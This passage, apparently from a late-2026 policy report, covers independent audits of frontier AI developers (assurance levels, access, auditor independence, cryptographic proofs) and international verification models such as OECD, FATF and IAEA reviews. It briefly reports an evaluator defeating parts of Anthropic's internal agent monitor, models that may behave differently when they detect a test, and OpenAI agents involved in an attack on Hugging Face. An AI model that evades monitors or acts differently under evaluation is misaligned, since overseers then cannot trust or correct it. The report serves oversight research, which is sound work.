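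Each company will therefore settle these terms in its contract with the auditor, much as companies have done with METR. A company could arrange a thorough audit, but it could also meet every deadline while choosing an undemanding auditor, limiting what the auditor sees and keeping the findings private.

Six large companies are also looking for auditors in a very small field. Conventional auditors may take on some of the work, since companies already use them to check ordinary computer security. But Brundage and colleagues found much less expertise in AI-specific risks, such as poorly protected model weights.

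The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is vaguer than the accord. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it on 9 November 2026. It promises outside testing "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. A signatory that allowed no outside testing could claim that none was appropriate, which would be hard to disprove.

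The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is firmer. Signing is voluntary, but signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate their models if they can find qualified ones. In return, regulators presume that companies that follow the code comply with the AI Act. Meta had not signed the code when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026, so its promise to hire an auditor under the White House accord may be its first general commitment of this kind.

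## What an independent audit of a safety claim needs

The White House accord lets each company and its auditor decide what the audit covers and who reads the findings. Brundage and colleagues propose terms that would make it harder for a company to arrange a weak audit. Illinois has already put some similar terms into law. From 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the state's AI safety act. This is the first such requirement in any American state, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

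### Criteria that a company could fail

An auditor needs a claim precise enough to turn out false. If a company states, "We test every new model for dangerous capabilities before release, and act on the results", the auditor has to decide what counts as a new model, which capabilities are dangerous, and what the company must do after a bad result.

If the auditor and the company settle these points only after seeing the evidence, they can choose definitions under which the company passes. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors write down their questions, measures and pass marks in advance, as scientists do when they pre-register a study. They also want auditors to choose their own tests, since a company would suggest tests it expects to pass. If a company refuses to define its terms, the auditor can report that nobody could check the claim.

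### Access to information

An auditor checking whether a company follows its own rules may need logs of training and testing, records of how the company used its computers, incident reports, meeting minutes and interviews with staff. Auditors also need versions of the model without its safeguards, to see what it could do if someone got around them. If a company refuses a request without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against it, in line with standards for financial audits. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, developers in Illinois will have to give auditors everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of documents they publish.

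In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested whether more access to a model always helps an auditor. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied each auditor's size, number of queries, and access to the model's internals.

| Task | Models examined | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people | 1,650 small models | More queries and a larger auditing network |
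| Tell whether a developer reported the model's real answer or substituted another | 1,500 small models | Access to the model's inner layers |
| Detect lies | Four large language models | Access to one inner layer, with little gain from more |

An auditor can sometimes make up for limited access by asking more questions. Access mattered most when the developer might be faking the evidence, but a company has the least reason to grant access in that situation. More access did not always help with kinds of lies that the auditing networks had not trained on.

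Unlike a real auditor, Goyal and colleagues knew the right answer in every case. They also did not study access to records or staff, so their results don't show that extra queries could replace interviews.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators work in a company's offices with access similar to that of its own safety staff. METR tried this in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. The exercise revealed several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. An outsider who could only prompt a model could not have looked for them. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host evaluators with this kind of access.

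Companies worry that such evaluators will leak their secrets. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), measures under discussion include having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Charnock and colleagues also suggest vetting evaluators and limiting what they can take off site. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers, for example by letting a small, separate team see the most sensitive files.

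These precedents are good evidence that audits need not cause leaks, but some precautions would weaken the audit. Employees who watch an evaluator will learn what the evaluator is looking for, and their colleagues may speak less freely in front of them. Brundage and colleagues instead want tests that the company cannot observe, so that it cannot prepare its models for the next round. Banning evaluators from working at two companies would also limit the use of scarce experts.

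### Independence and payment

An auditor who owns shares in a company, hopes to work there or designed the safeguards under review has a reason to judge it leniently. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in a company they audit, and require a waiting period when people move between auditors and AI companies. They would also limit how much of its income an audit firm can earn from one client. In other industries the limit is often 10% or 15% of annual fees, but Brundage and colleagues accept that it may have to be higher for frontier AI, where auditors have few clients.

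Auditors may also need protection from the companies they criticise. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research showing that people who probe models risk losing access to them or facing legal threats. Brundage and colleagues propose a legal "safe harbour" for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice, as long as victims of harm still have someone to sue.

Keeping payment from influencing the auditor is harder. The Illinois bill allowed the developer to pay the auditor but not to make payment depend on the results, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. That rule would stop a company from paying a bonus for a clean report, but an auditor could still expect to lose next year's contract over a harsh one. Brundage and colleagues consider this a serious risk and cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard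 as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients.

Brundage and colleagues suggest several other sources of money for audits, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, and an industry-wide levy. Insurers are a promising choice because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But there is little evidence on how well any of these models works, and Brundage and colleagues do not recommend one. They wanted to see progress by the end of 2026. Under both the accord and the Illinois law, companies still hire their own auditors.

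*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades independence on four levels, from lowest to highest: a self-review, a review by another team in the same organisation, a review by a separate organisation that the company pays, and a review by a third party such as a regulator. The protocol applies a similar test to AI tools, giving the lowest grade to a model that checks work by its own model family. By that standard, using GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts of other OpenAI agents after the Hugging Face attack was a weakness, even though the people in charge came from outside.

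Government auditors would avoid the payment problem but may face political pressure. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the US government's AI safety centre, an independent part of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some non-profit evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Many of its members worry about AI catastrophes.

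Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public oversight, partly because governments struggle to hire enough experts. They propose a body that would accredit auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. They base it on the American board that has overseen the auditors of public companies since the Enron scandal. Several governments would appoint the new body's members, so that no single government or industry could control it.

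### Competence

An audit of a frontier developer needs different experts to judge whether a model could help build a biological weapon, whether a thief could copy its weights, and whether managers ignored a warning. Brundage and colleagues expect audit firms to work in teams, with a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the whole result.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that experts on AI models and professional auditors have different skills, and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything. Desai criticises the White House accord for not defining who may carry out an assessment or what independence requires. Schellman sells AI assurance, so it would probably benefit from stricter requirements for assessors, but the accord does leave both points undefined.

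A shortage of experts could lower audit standards if demand rises suddenly. Companies with a deadline would hire whoever was available, and the cheapest audit would probably be the shallowest. A professional auditor makes this argument in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) and warns that careless auditors will undercut careful ones unless the accord includes rules for both.

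Brundage and colleagues believe auditors could probably cover all frontier developers at the lower levels of assurance, but not at the highest. They suggest training academic researchers, who already have many of the technical skills, and letting people without accreditation do limited technical work. AI tools could also do some of the reading and testing. *Who Audits Whom* would allow this if a named person with the authority to withhold the audit opinion takes responsibility for it.

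### The whole company, more than once

An accurate finding about one model can give a false picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor examines the best-known model and misses a riskier one, such as a version that only staff use.
- The company changes a filter or adds a tool after the audit, so customers no longer use what the auditor tested.
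- Each part of a system is safe by itself, but the parts are dangerous together, as when an agent combines many harmless-looking steps.
- The company protects its public product well but leaves its model weights where a thief could copy them.

To avoid these mistakes, auditors need to examine a company's models, its computers and how it makes decisions. They also have to repeat their checks, because a finding may be out of date within weeks. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing slow-changing matters such as management and safety culture once or twice a year, holding extra reviews after releases and serious incidents, and using software to watch for changes in a model's behaviour. A certificate would name the version and settings it covered, and lapse if they changed significantly.

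There is no agreement on how large a change must be to count as significant. Google's update to Deep Think shows why this matters, since a company could avoid a new audit by calling a new model an update. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment with public reports at least every three months. Illinois's annual audit is much less frequent and may come months after a model's release.

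### A result that outsiders can read

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state what the auditor examined and left out, how much confidence the work justifies, what the auditor concluded and why, and what the company should fix. The company's board would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary with the auditor's statement that it is fair.

Companies need to remove some details from evaluators' reports, but they may be tempted to remove embarrassing ones too. Charnock and colleagues would give the company a narrow right to redact sensitive information and leave all other editorial decisions to the evaluator, who would tell readers whether the redactions affected the conclusions. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI has made a similar promise. But Reuters reported in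 October 2026, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Another person told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can be what readers need to judge a model's risk.

According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the Illinois law gives no state body an explicit right to see an unredacted audit report, although the developer must keep one for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

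### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion warrants. A higher level means more confidence in the finding, whether good or bad, so an AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

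| Level | Time | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with its safeguards on and off; its written reasoning; a few internal documents; key staff | Most of what the company says about its practices |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Several systems, including some of their inner workings; samples of logs; decision records; staff from different departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
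| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision; full model internals and training data; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus logs that reveal tampering, checks on the computer hardware and unannounced inspections | That nobody has invented a way to cheat that the designers of the checks did not foresee |

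Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can catch mistakes and carelessness but would probably miss deliberate fraud. An AAL-3 audit should catch most concealment, and an AAL-4 audit is meant to catch even determined, well-funded cheating. Brundage and colleagues compare AAL-4 to the checks that arms-control treaties require.

In January 2026 they placed the best existing practice at AAL-1, with METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first examples. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They expected AAL-2 to become possible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it. METR's 2026 pilot with four companies only partly met AAL-2, because it covered unreleased models but not compliance with published policies.

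AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon, and they described both dates as uncertain.

### One claim at each level

The company's claim that it tests every new model and acts on the results has four parts, and each needs different evidence.

| Part of the claim | Records and logs | Interviews and repeat tests | What would expose a false claim |
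|---|---|---|---|
| "every new model" | A full list of model versions; records of computer use | Ask engineers which models they use internally | A model in use, or a large block of computer time, that is missing from the list |
| "test for dangerous capabilities" | Test plans, raw outputs and scores | Repeat some tests on a version without safeguards | Scores that the auditor cannot reproduce, or a dangerous skill that the tests missed |
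| "before release" | Dated test results and release logs | Check that the released model is the one the company tested | A test dated after the release, or a different model |
| "act on the results" | Release checklists, sign-offs and exceptions | Ask safety staff when they last delayed a launch, and why | A result over the company's limit, followed by a launch with no new safeguard |

Suppose the company's list shows 20 releases in the past year. At AAL-1, the auditor spends a few weeks on one of them, testing the model, reading the company's test report and asking staff how they decided to release it. This might reveal a skill that the company's tests missed, or a document that contradicts the claim. If it reveals neither, the auditor can report finding no sign that the company broke its rule for that model, but must rely on the company's own statements about the other 19.

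At AAL-2, the auditor might choose five of the 20 releases, repeat some of the tests for each, and compare the dates in the test and release logs. The auditor could also ask staff in different departments how launches work in practice. The auditor could then conclude that the company followed its rule in those five cases. But if the company had skipped the tests for two of the 20, a random sample of five would miss both about 55% of the time. The auditor would also be unlikely to find a model that the company had left off the list.

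An AAL-3 auditor would follow release decisions as they happened and compare what the company had declared with its total use of computing power, which should reveal any large undeclared training run. If the monitoring tools were accurate, the auditor could conclude that the company had tested every model above an agreed size. At AAL-4, several separate teams would also check the tools and the hardware, and offer rewards to employees who reported hidden computers. The conclusion would then hold even if the company had tried hard to deceive the auditors.

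The promise to "act on the results" may remain uncertain at any level. If no model has ever exceeded the company's limit, the auditor cannot observe how managers respond when one does. The auditor could check that someone has the authority to stop a launch, or ask the company to run a drill, but neither would show how managers would behave when a valuable product is ready to sell.

### What a test can establish

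Even an auditor with perfect records may be unable to tell whether the company's tests are good enough. A tester needs only one clear success to show that a model can carry out a certain cyberattack, but to show that it can't, the tester would have to rule out every instruction, tool and piece of extra training that might bring out the skill.

Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts to attack a model and all of them fail. By a standard statistical rule, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1% (3 divided by 300) at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 similar attempts would succeed about ten times on average. The calculation applies only to attempts like the tester's, so someone with a better method might succeed far more often. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

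Auditors can deal with some of this by limiting their conclusions. In an example Brundage and colleagues give for AAL-1, the auditor reports finding no evidence, in three weeks with ordinary access, that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Readers learn how hard the auditor looked, and the statement would still be true if somebody discovered the ability a month later.

Auditors can also test a company's testers by giving them a model that the auditors know has a dangerous skill and seeing whether the testers find it. *Who Audits Whom* recommends that auditors who have measured their own methods report both how often those methods catch a problem and how often they raise a false alarm. Both rates are needed because a method that flagged every model as dangerous would catch every dangerous model but be useless. A good result in a test with planted problems applies only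 to the kinds of problem that were planted.

### Proving a fact without revealing the model

It would reduce the conflict between access and secrecy if a company could prove a fact about its model without handing the model over. One method uses a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer chip that hides its contents from the rest of the machine. The company puts in its model, the auditor puts in private test questions, and only the agreed results come out. This hides the model's weights from the auditor and the questions from the company, so the company cannot train the model to answer them.

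Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with OpenMined's PySyft software on Nvidia H100 chips. According to Brundage and colleagues, as of January 2026 these trials had used only small models that were not in commercial use. The method would have to become much more efficient before auditors could use it on frontier models.

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of sealed hardware. It works roughly like this:

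1. The company publishes a "commitment", a digital fingerprint that ties it to one exact model without revealing the model.
2. It runs an agreed calculation on that model, such as a test of whether it treats two groups equally.
3. It publishes the result with a mathematical proof that the committed model produced it.
4. Anyone can check the proof, but learns nothing else about the model.

If the company later changes the model, the new version will not match the old version's fingerprint. Researchers are developing proofs for privacy, fairness and whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, but these take too much computing power to be practical at scale.

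Even a perfect proof would confirm only the model's score, not that the test measured anything important or that the company had no other models. To find hidden models, auditors would need a reliable record of how the company had used its computers. Researchers are working on "proof of training", which would let a company show that a declared training run had produced a particular model. Auditors could then spot computer time that no declared run explained. Brundage and colleagues list proof of training among the methods that still need research and trials.

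An auditor also has to know that customers are using the model that passed the test. The auditor can send questions to the public version and compare its answers with those of the tested version. This may detect changes to the weights, but researchers do not yet know how reliably. They have done little work on detecting other changes, such as new filters or instructions.

Until these methods are ready, auditors will rely mainly on older ones, such as working on site, vetting staff and dividing sensitive files among several people. The older methods protect secrets less completely, but they work with today's models. They can also cover interviews and decision records, which no proof about a model can replace.

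### Cost and box-ticking

Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit would cost $1 million or more, and AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. They describe these figures as very uncertain. Even the higher figures are a tiny share of a large developer's revenue, so price is a weak objection for the biggest companies. Staff would also have to spend time answering questions and finding documents.

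The objection is stronger for small firms. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a start-up might abandon a product if it could not afford even a basic audit. They propose matching the level of the audit to the risk. This would help, but somebody would have to judge the risk before the audit.

Critics also fear that audits will turn into box-ticking, because a company that knows what an auditor will measure can improve its result without improving safety. For example, if auditors count how many staff have completed safety training, a company can shorten the course so that more people finish it. The conditions companies set for outside assessors may also favour fast, quantitative tests over slower studies of how people use a system, a concern cited in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

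Many of Brundage and colleagues' proposals are meant to prevent this. Auditors would keep some tests secret and widen their inquiry if they found something unexpected, and the oversight body could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. However, outsiders cannot judge tests they have not seen. Auditors who are free to widen their inquiry are also harder to compare with one another, so a company might look for a lenient one. The oversight body, which does not yet exist, would have to prevent that.

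### No agreed standard of "safe"

An auditor can more easily check whether a company kept its safety commitments than whether those commitments were sufficient. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has developed detailed, widely accepted criteria for auditing frontier AI, and that most existing laws require companies to have a safety policy but specify little about its contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have discussed creating an industry standards body, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. Such a body could write precise rules quickly, but the companies would set the standard for their own audits.

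Audits are useful even without a standard. An auditor can establish that a company tested a model on a certain date, or launched it despite a bad result, without deciding how much risk is acceptable. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to compare companies with the industry's best practice, which would show when a policy was unusually weak. How much risk the public should accept is a political question, and they mention proposals for governments to set the limit and private bodies to work out how to meet it.

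Illinois has not set such a limit. Its audits will check whether companies comply with their own standards, as *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains. A company with a demanding safety framework could therefore fail its audit while a company with a vague one passes.

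## How other international bodies check what they are told

Governments also check one another's claims about bribery, money laundering and nuclear material. These checks start from self-reports, as the OECD's policy database does, but outsiders then visit the country and compare what they find with what its government reported.

| System | Legal basis | Who checks | Who pays | What can follow a failure |
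|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD anti-bribery reviews | A treaty | Officials from two other countries, with OECD staff | Examining countries pay their experts' travel, the reviewed country hosts, and the OECD pays for its own staff | Extra reports, visits to ministers, public warnings |
| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) evaluations | A commitment that governments make on joining | Officials from other members, with FATF staff | Members, which also lend the assessors | Closer follow-up, or a place on a public list |
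| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards | A treaty, plus an agreement with each state | Inspectors whom the IAEA employs | Member states, through the agency's budget | A report to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions |

### Peer review of bribery laws

The 46 parties to the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997 must make it a crime to bribe foreign officials. Article 12 also obliges them to cooperate in monitoring one another, and the OECD (2024) describes the reviews as compulsory. The first round looked only at whether each country's laws met the Convention's standard, and later rounds looked at whether anyone enforced them. In its guide to the current round, the OECD (2023) sets out these steps:

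1. The country answers a standard questionnaire and extra questions about its own weak points, and supplies laws and court decisions.
2. Two other countries normally send two experts each, who spend two to four days there with OECD staff. They question officials, judges, companies and campaigners, and compare the answers.
3. The experts and staff draft a report, which the country can correct or comment on.
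4. The Working Group on Bribery, to which all the parties belong, adopts the report. The country under review can have its views recorded but has no veto.
5. The OECD publishes the report. Within two years the country must report back, and the Group decides whether it has carried out each recommendation fully, partly or not at all.

The follow-up gives outsiders a public record of what a government failed to do, which no AI registry provides. According to the National Law Review, Spain had done nothing on 34 of the 70 recommendations its peers made, and Italy had done nothing on 23 of 48, almost half in each case. Spain had fully carried out 15 and Italy 18.

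The biggest weakness of these reviews is that a country can withhold anything its own laws protect. In December 2006 Britain dropped an investigation into whether the arms company BAE Systems had paid bribes to win the Al Yamamah contract with Saudi Arabia. The government cited national security, for which the Convention makes no exception. The following June, Transparency International's *UK actions on Saudi defence contract are blow to Anti-Bribery Convention* (2007) reported that Britain had publicly admitted withholding key information from the Working Group.

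By then the Group had decided to examine Britain again, as the OECD (2007) announced after the Group's March meeting. The resulting report, the OECD's *United Kingdom* (2008), describes the examination by experts from Canada and France. Britain received 125 questions and left many unanswered, including some about Al Yamamah. It did not number its answers to match the questions, so the examiners had trouble telling which questions it had skipped.

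The examiners got much of their evidence on the peer review's most important question from a British court case. Campaigners had challenged the decision to drop the investigation, and during the case the government released documents from the time, some of them redacted.

In a harsh report, the Group demanded quarterly written progress reports and warned that British companies might face extra checks from business partners and development banks. Parliament passed a new Bribery Act in April 2010, just over ten years after the Group first urged Britain to change its law, but the Al Yamamah investigation stayed closed. The review probably helped bring about the Act, but the Ministry of Justice's *Bribery Act 2010* (2018) mentions it as one influence among several, and the government's own law reform advisers had proposed a new law in 1998.

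### Money laundering evaluations

FATF, which the G7 set up in 1989, writes international standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. Its standards are not a treaty. Governments agree to be evaluated when they join FATF or one of its regional counterparts, according to FinIntegrity's *Understanding the FATF* (2026). FATF's procedures set a minimum number of assessors for members to contribute.

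A country first gives FATF information about its laws and the risks it faces. Assessors then visit, question officials and private firms, and draft a report for the members to discuss and adopt. They grade the country's laws separately from how well its measures work in practice, so a government cannot earn a good grade for results just by passing a law. Of the four questions about a claim, FATF asks both whether a measure exists and whether it works.

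The latest evaluation of the United States shows how much an evaluation can achieve against a powerful country. FATF (2026) and two regional bodies based it on a visit in March 2026. The United States received the lowest grade, "Low", for transparency about who owns companies and was placed in "enhanced follow-up", which means more frequent reporting (Pycraft, 2026, *FATF US evaluation 2026*). FATF had given it the same grade in 2016.

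In between, Congress passed a law requiring companies to tell the Treasury who owned them. The Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). The permanent exemption came five months after the assessors' visit. Pycraft adds that a separate request, if approved, would allow disposal of ownership reports that companies had already filed.

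The Treasury had already published the exemption, so FATF's evaluation did not reveal it. The evaluation added an official judgement from other governments that American measures were not working. *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the evaluation also criticised the regulation of professionals outside finance. So far, the United States has not restored the reporting rule.

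FATF has more influence over countries that depend on foreign banks. AMLP Forum's *FATF's Fifth Round Procedures introduce a risk-based, time-sensitive evaluation cycle* reports that countries now have three years to fix key deficiencies or may be publicly listed. To get off the list for increased monitoring, a country must complete an agreed action plan and pass another visit. Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco came off on 30 October 2026 (Newsroom America, *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List*, 2026). FATF also has a second, more serious list, on which it calls for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea and for extra checks on business with Myanmar.

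These lists hurt the listed countries because banks around the world act on them. Nobody would automatically act on a similar list of countries with poor AI oversight, so its publisher would have to persuade governments to respond, for example by limiting purchases of AI services from those countries.

### Nuclear safeguards

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires its members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards. Each state declares its nuclear material and the places that hold it, keeps accounts, and reports changes. For each plant, inspectors can then do a simple calculation:

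*material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock*

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships out 30 kg. It should have 110 kg left. If inspectors measure 109 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for. That may be a measurement error or a theft, and inspectors have to judge which is more likely. The IAEA's benchmark for the amount of plutonium from which somebody might make a bomb is 8 kg. Inspectors also take samples, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits.

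In 1992 IAEA sampling exposed a false declaration by North Korea. The country had reported separating a small amount of plutonium once, but the samples indicated that it had done so more than once. When the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused. The IAEA reported it to the Security Council in 1993, but the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test. By then North Korea had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

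Accounting for declared material can miss undeclared activity, as it did in Iraq. In the 1980s inspectors regularly checked the material Iraq declared and reported no serious problem. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers found a secret uranium enrichment programme, partly at a site the IAEA had been visiting. The agency had been checking whether Iraq's declaration was correct but not whether it was complete. In 1997 it introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places, though states can choose whether to sign it.

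### Peer review of AI policies

The OECD could test governments' claims about AI policy with methods it already uses. It has contact points who can answer a questionnaire, a committee where governments discuss AI, and staff with experience of country reviews. The AI Principles are not binding, so governments would have to volunteer or agree to a new commitment. This would not require a treaty, since FATF carries out serious evaluations without one.

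Examiners could check whether a government follows its policy by asking for evidence that is missing from a database entry. In France, they could ask to read the unpublished evaluation of the national AI strategy, compare the budget with what ministries had spent, and ask researchers whether they had received the money. In the United States, they could ask federal agencies which rules they had repealed under President Trump's AI order.

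The OECD's database holds an average of nearly 30 initiatives per jurisdiction, and four expert examiners on a short visit could investigate only a few properly. The examiners should choose which ones, because a government would prefer to show them its successes.

Secrecy would also limit the reviews. If examiners asked California how well it handles reports of AI incidents, officials could describe the process but might be unable to show them any reports, because state law keeps the reports confidential. The examiners would also be assessing the regulator's work, without checking whether what OpenAI had told it was true.

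Membership is another limit. China, one of the two leading AI powers, belongs to neither the OECD nor its Working Group on Bribery, so an OECD review of AI policy would probably leave it out. Both China and the United States are members of FATF.

Examiners from other governments might be lenient because they expect their own countries to be examined. The British case suggests that they are not always lenient, although Canada and France were criticising a law that Britain's own anti-fraud chief had repeatedly called antiquated. A government that had invested heavily in AI might be less willing to criticise another for doing the same.

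### What counting chips could show

Inspectors can account for plutonium because it is a physical material that is hard to make. A trained AI model is a set of files that someone can copy in secret, so proposals for verifying AI agreements concentrate on the specialised chips that developers need to train large models, and on the data centres that hold the chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes joint monitoring of the entrances used to move chips in and out of a data centre, modelled on a US–Soviet arms-control treaty. Cameras inside would watch for anyone adding, removing or altering chips. Data centres already have fences and cameras, and the paper estimates that monitoring the entrances would be feasible in less than two years.

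A chip count sets an upper limit on how much training a site can do:

*training operations = chips × operations per chip per second × share of that speed achieved × seconds*

Nvidia's H100 chip can carry out roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. If training achieves 40% of that, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in California's AI safety law, would take about 29 days on 100,000 chips, about 290 days on 10,000, and almost eight years on 1,000. An inspector who confirmed that a site had only 1,000 such chips could therefore rule out a run of that size there for years. But a company might combine chips from several sites, so the inspector would need to know about the others.

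A chip count at the 100,000-chip site would not show whether the owner was training a new model or using existing ones to answer customers' questions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with notes, would ban large-scale training but allow existing services to continue. It suggests limiting the speed of connections between chips, because that speed matters more for large training runs than for serving customers. Inspectors outside the building could also look for clues in its power use, heat and network traffic. These clues are harder to interpret at a site with a mixture of chips, because older ones use more energy for the same work.

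Undeclared chips pose the same problem for inspectors as Iraq's secret programme did. Monitoring the entrance of a declared data centre doesn't help them find an undeclared one. Inspectors might track each chip from the factory to its owner, since only a few factories can make the most advanced chips. But companies already own large numbers of chips, and smugglers move some across borders.

Even a complete count would reveal very little about whether a model was safe. Two developers could use the same number of chips for the same time, but only one might test its model for dangerous capabilities. Someone with a copy of a model can often remove its safeguards with a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train it. Training methods also improve, so a limit on computing power that prevents dangerous models one year may be too high the next.

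A chip inspector at OpenAI's data centre would have counted the same number of chips before and after the attack on Hugging Face. Finding out what the agents did required transcripts, and judging whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate would have required an audit.

### Where international proposals stood in December 2026

In early December 2026, no international body had a general right to inspect AI companies or data centres. The most prominent call for an international body to oversee AI came from the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, who spoke at a summit in Barbados on 23 November. He urged governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses.

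Guterres suggested that countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", as quoted in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). In Xinhua's reporting of both statements, he did not specify who would do the verifying, what they could inspect or who would pay.

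The UN already has two bodies that could contribute. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025, has 40 experts who assess existing research. Guterres said it gives all countries the same evidence to work from. The panel could tell governments how reliable a type of safety test is, but it has no power to make a company hand over its test results. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where every country can take part.

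National AI safety and security institutes have more practical experience. Nine countries and the EU launched an international network of them in November 2024, and its members have tested models together to compare their methods. This work could produce the common tests that Guterres wants. But the network has no inspectors of its own, and its members can share only what companies and their own governments allow. China is not a founding member.

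### Sovereignty, secrecy, cost and withdrawal

The United States is unlikely to welcome foreign inspectors soon. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) contrasts Guterres's proposal with the White House accord, which relies mainly on self-regulation. Some data centres also serve armed forces and intelligence agencies, so governments could cite national security to refuse inspections, as Britain did to avoid answering questions about Al Yamamah.

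Nuclear safeguards are a less encouraging precedent for AI than they appear, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts five nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, from the safeguards it requires of its other members. An AI agreement that exempted the same states would not cover most of the world's leading AI developers.

Companies and governments have good reason to worry that inspections could expose secrets, since an inspector from a rival country could learn how a company trains its models. The risk depends on what inspectors need to see. Someone counting chips at an entrance does not have to read a company's code, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* proposes pointing cameras at the chips. An agency could also employ its own inspectors, as the IAEA does, although staff can still leak or spy. Peer review of government policy would require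 access to fewer secrets.

Cost is a weak objection to peer review, which mainly requires a few experts, a visit of several days and staff time. Governments already pay for these in other fields. Monitoring data centres would cost much more, particularly if inspectors had to watch them continuously. The IAEA spends well over €100 million a year on safeguards. That would be a small sum for the AI industry, but nobody has agreed to collect it.

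The risk of withdrawal is more serious, because governments can leave an agreement when the checks become inconvenient, as North Korea did. They can also stay in the agreement but stop doing the work. The United States paused enforcement of its law against foreign bribery in 2025 without leaving the Anti-Bribery Convention. Nephew (2026) argues in *A Year Later* that the pause, staff cuts and reversals on sanctions weakened American enforcement and leadership against corruption.

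Withdrawal at least warns other countries. When North Korea refused to allow an inspection in 1993, they could infer that it probably had something to hide, years before its first nuclear test. Companies that leave a voluntary scheme give a weaker signal, since they may just want to avoid the paperwork. Governments could make leaving harder by requiring anyone who buys large numbers of advanced chips to accept inspections, but that would work only if the main chip-producing countries agreed to enforce the requirement.
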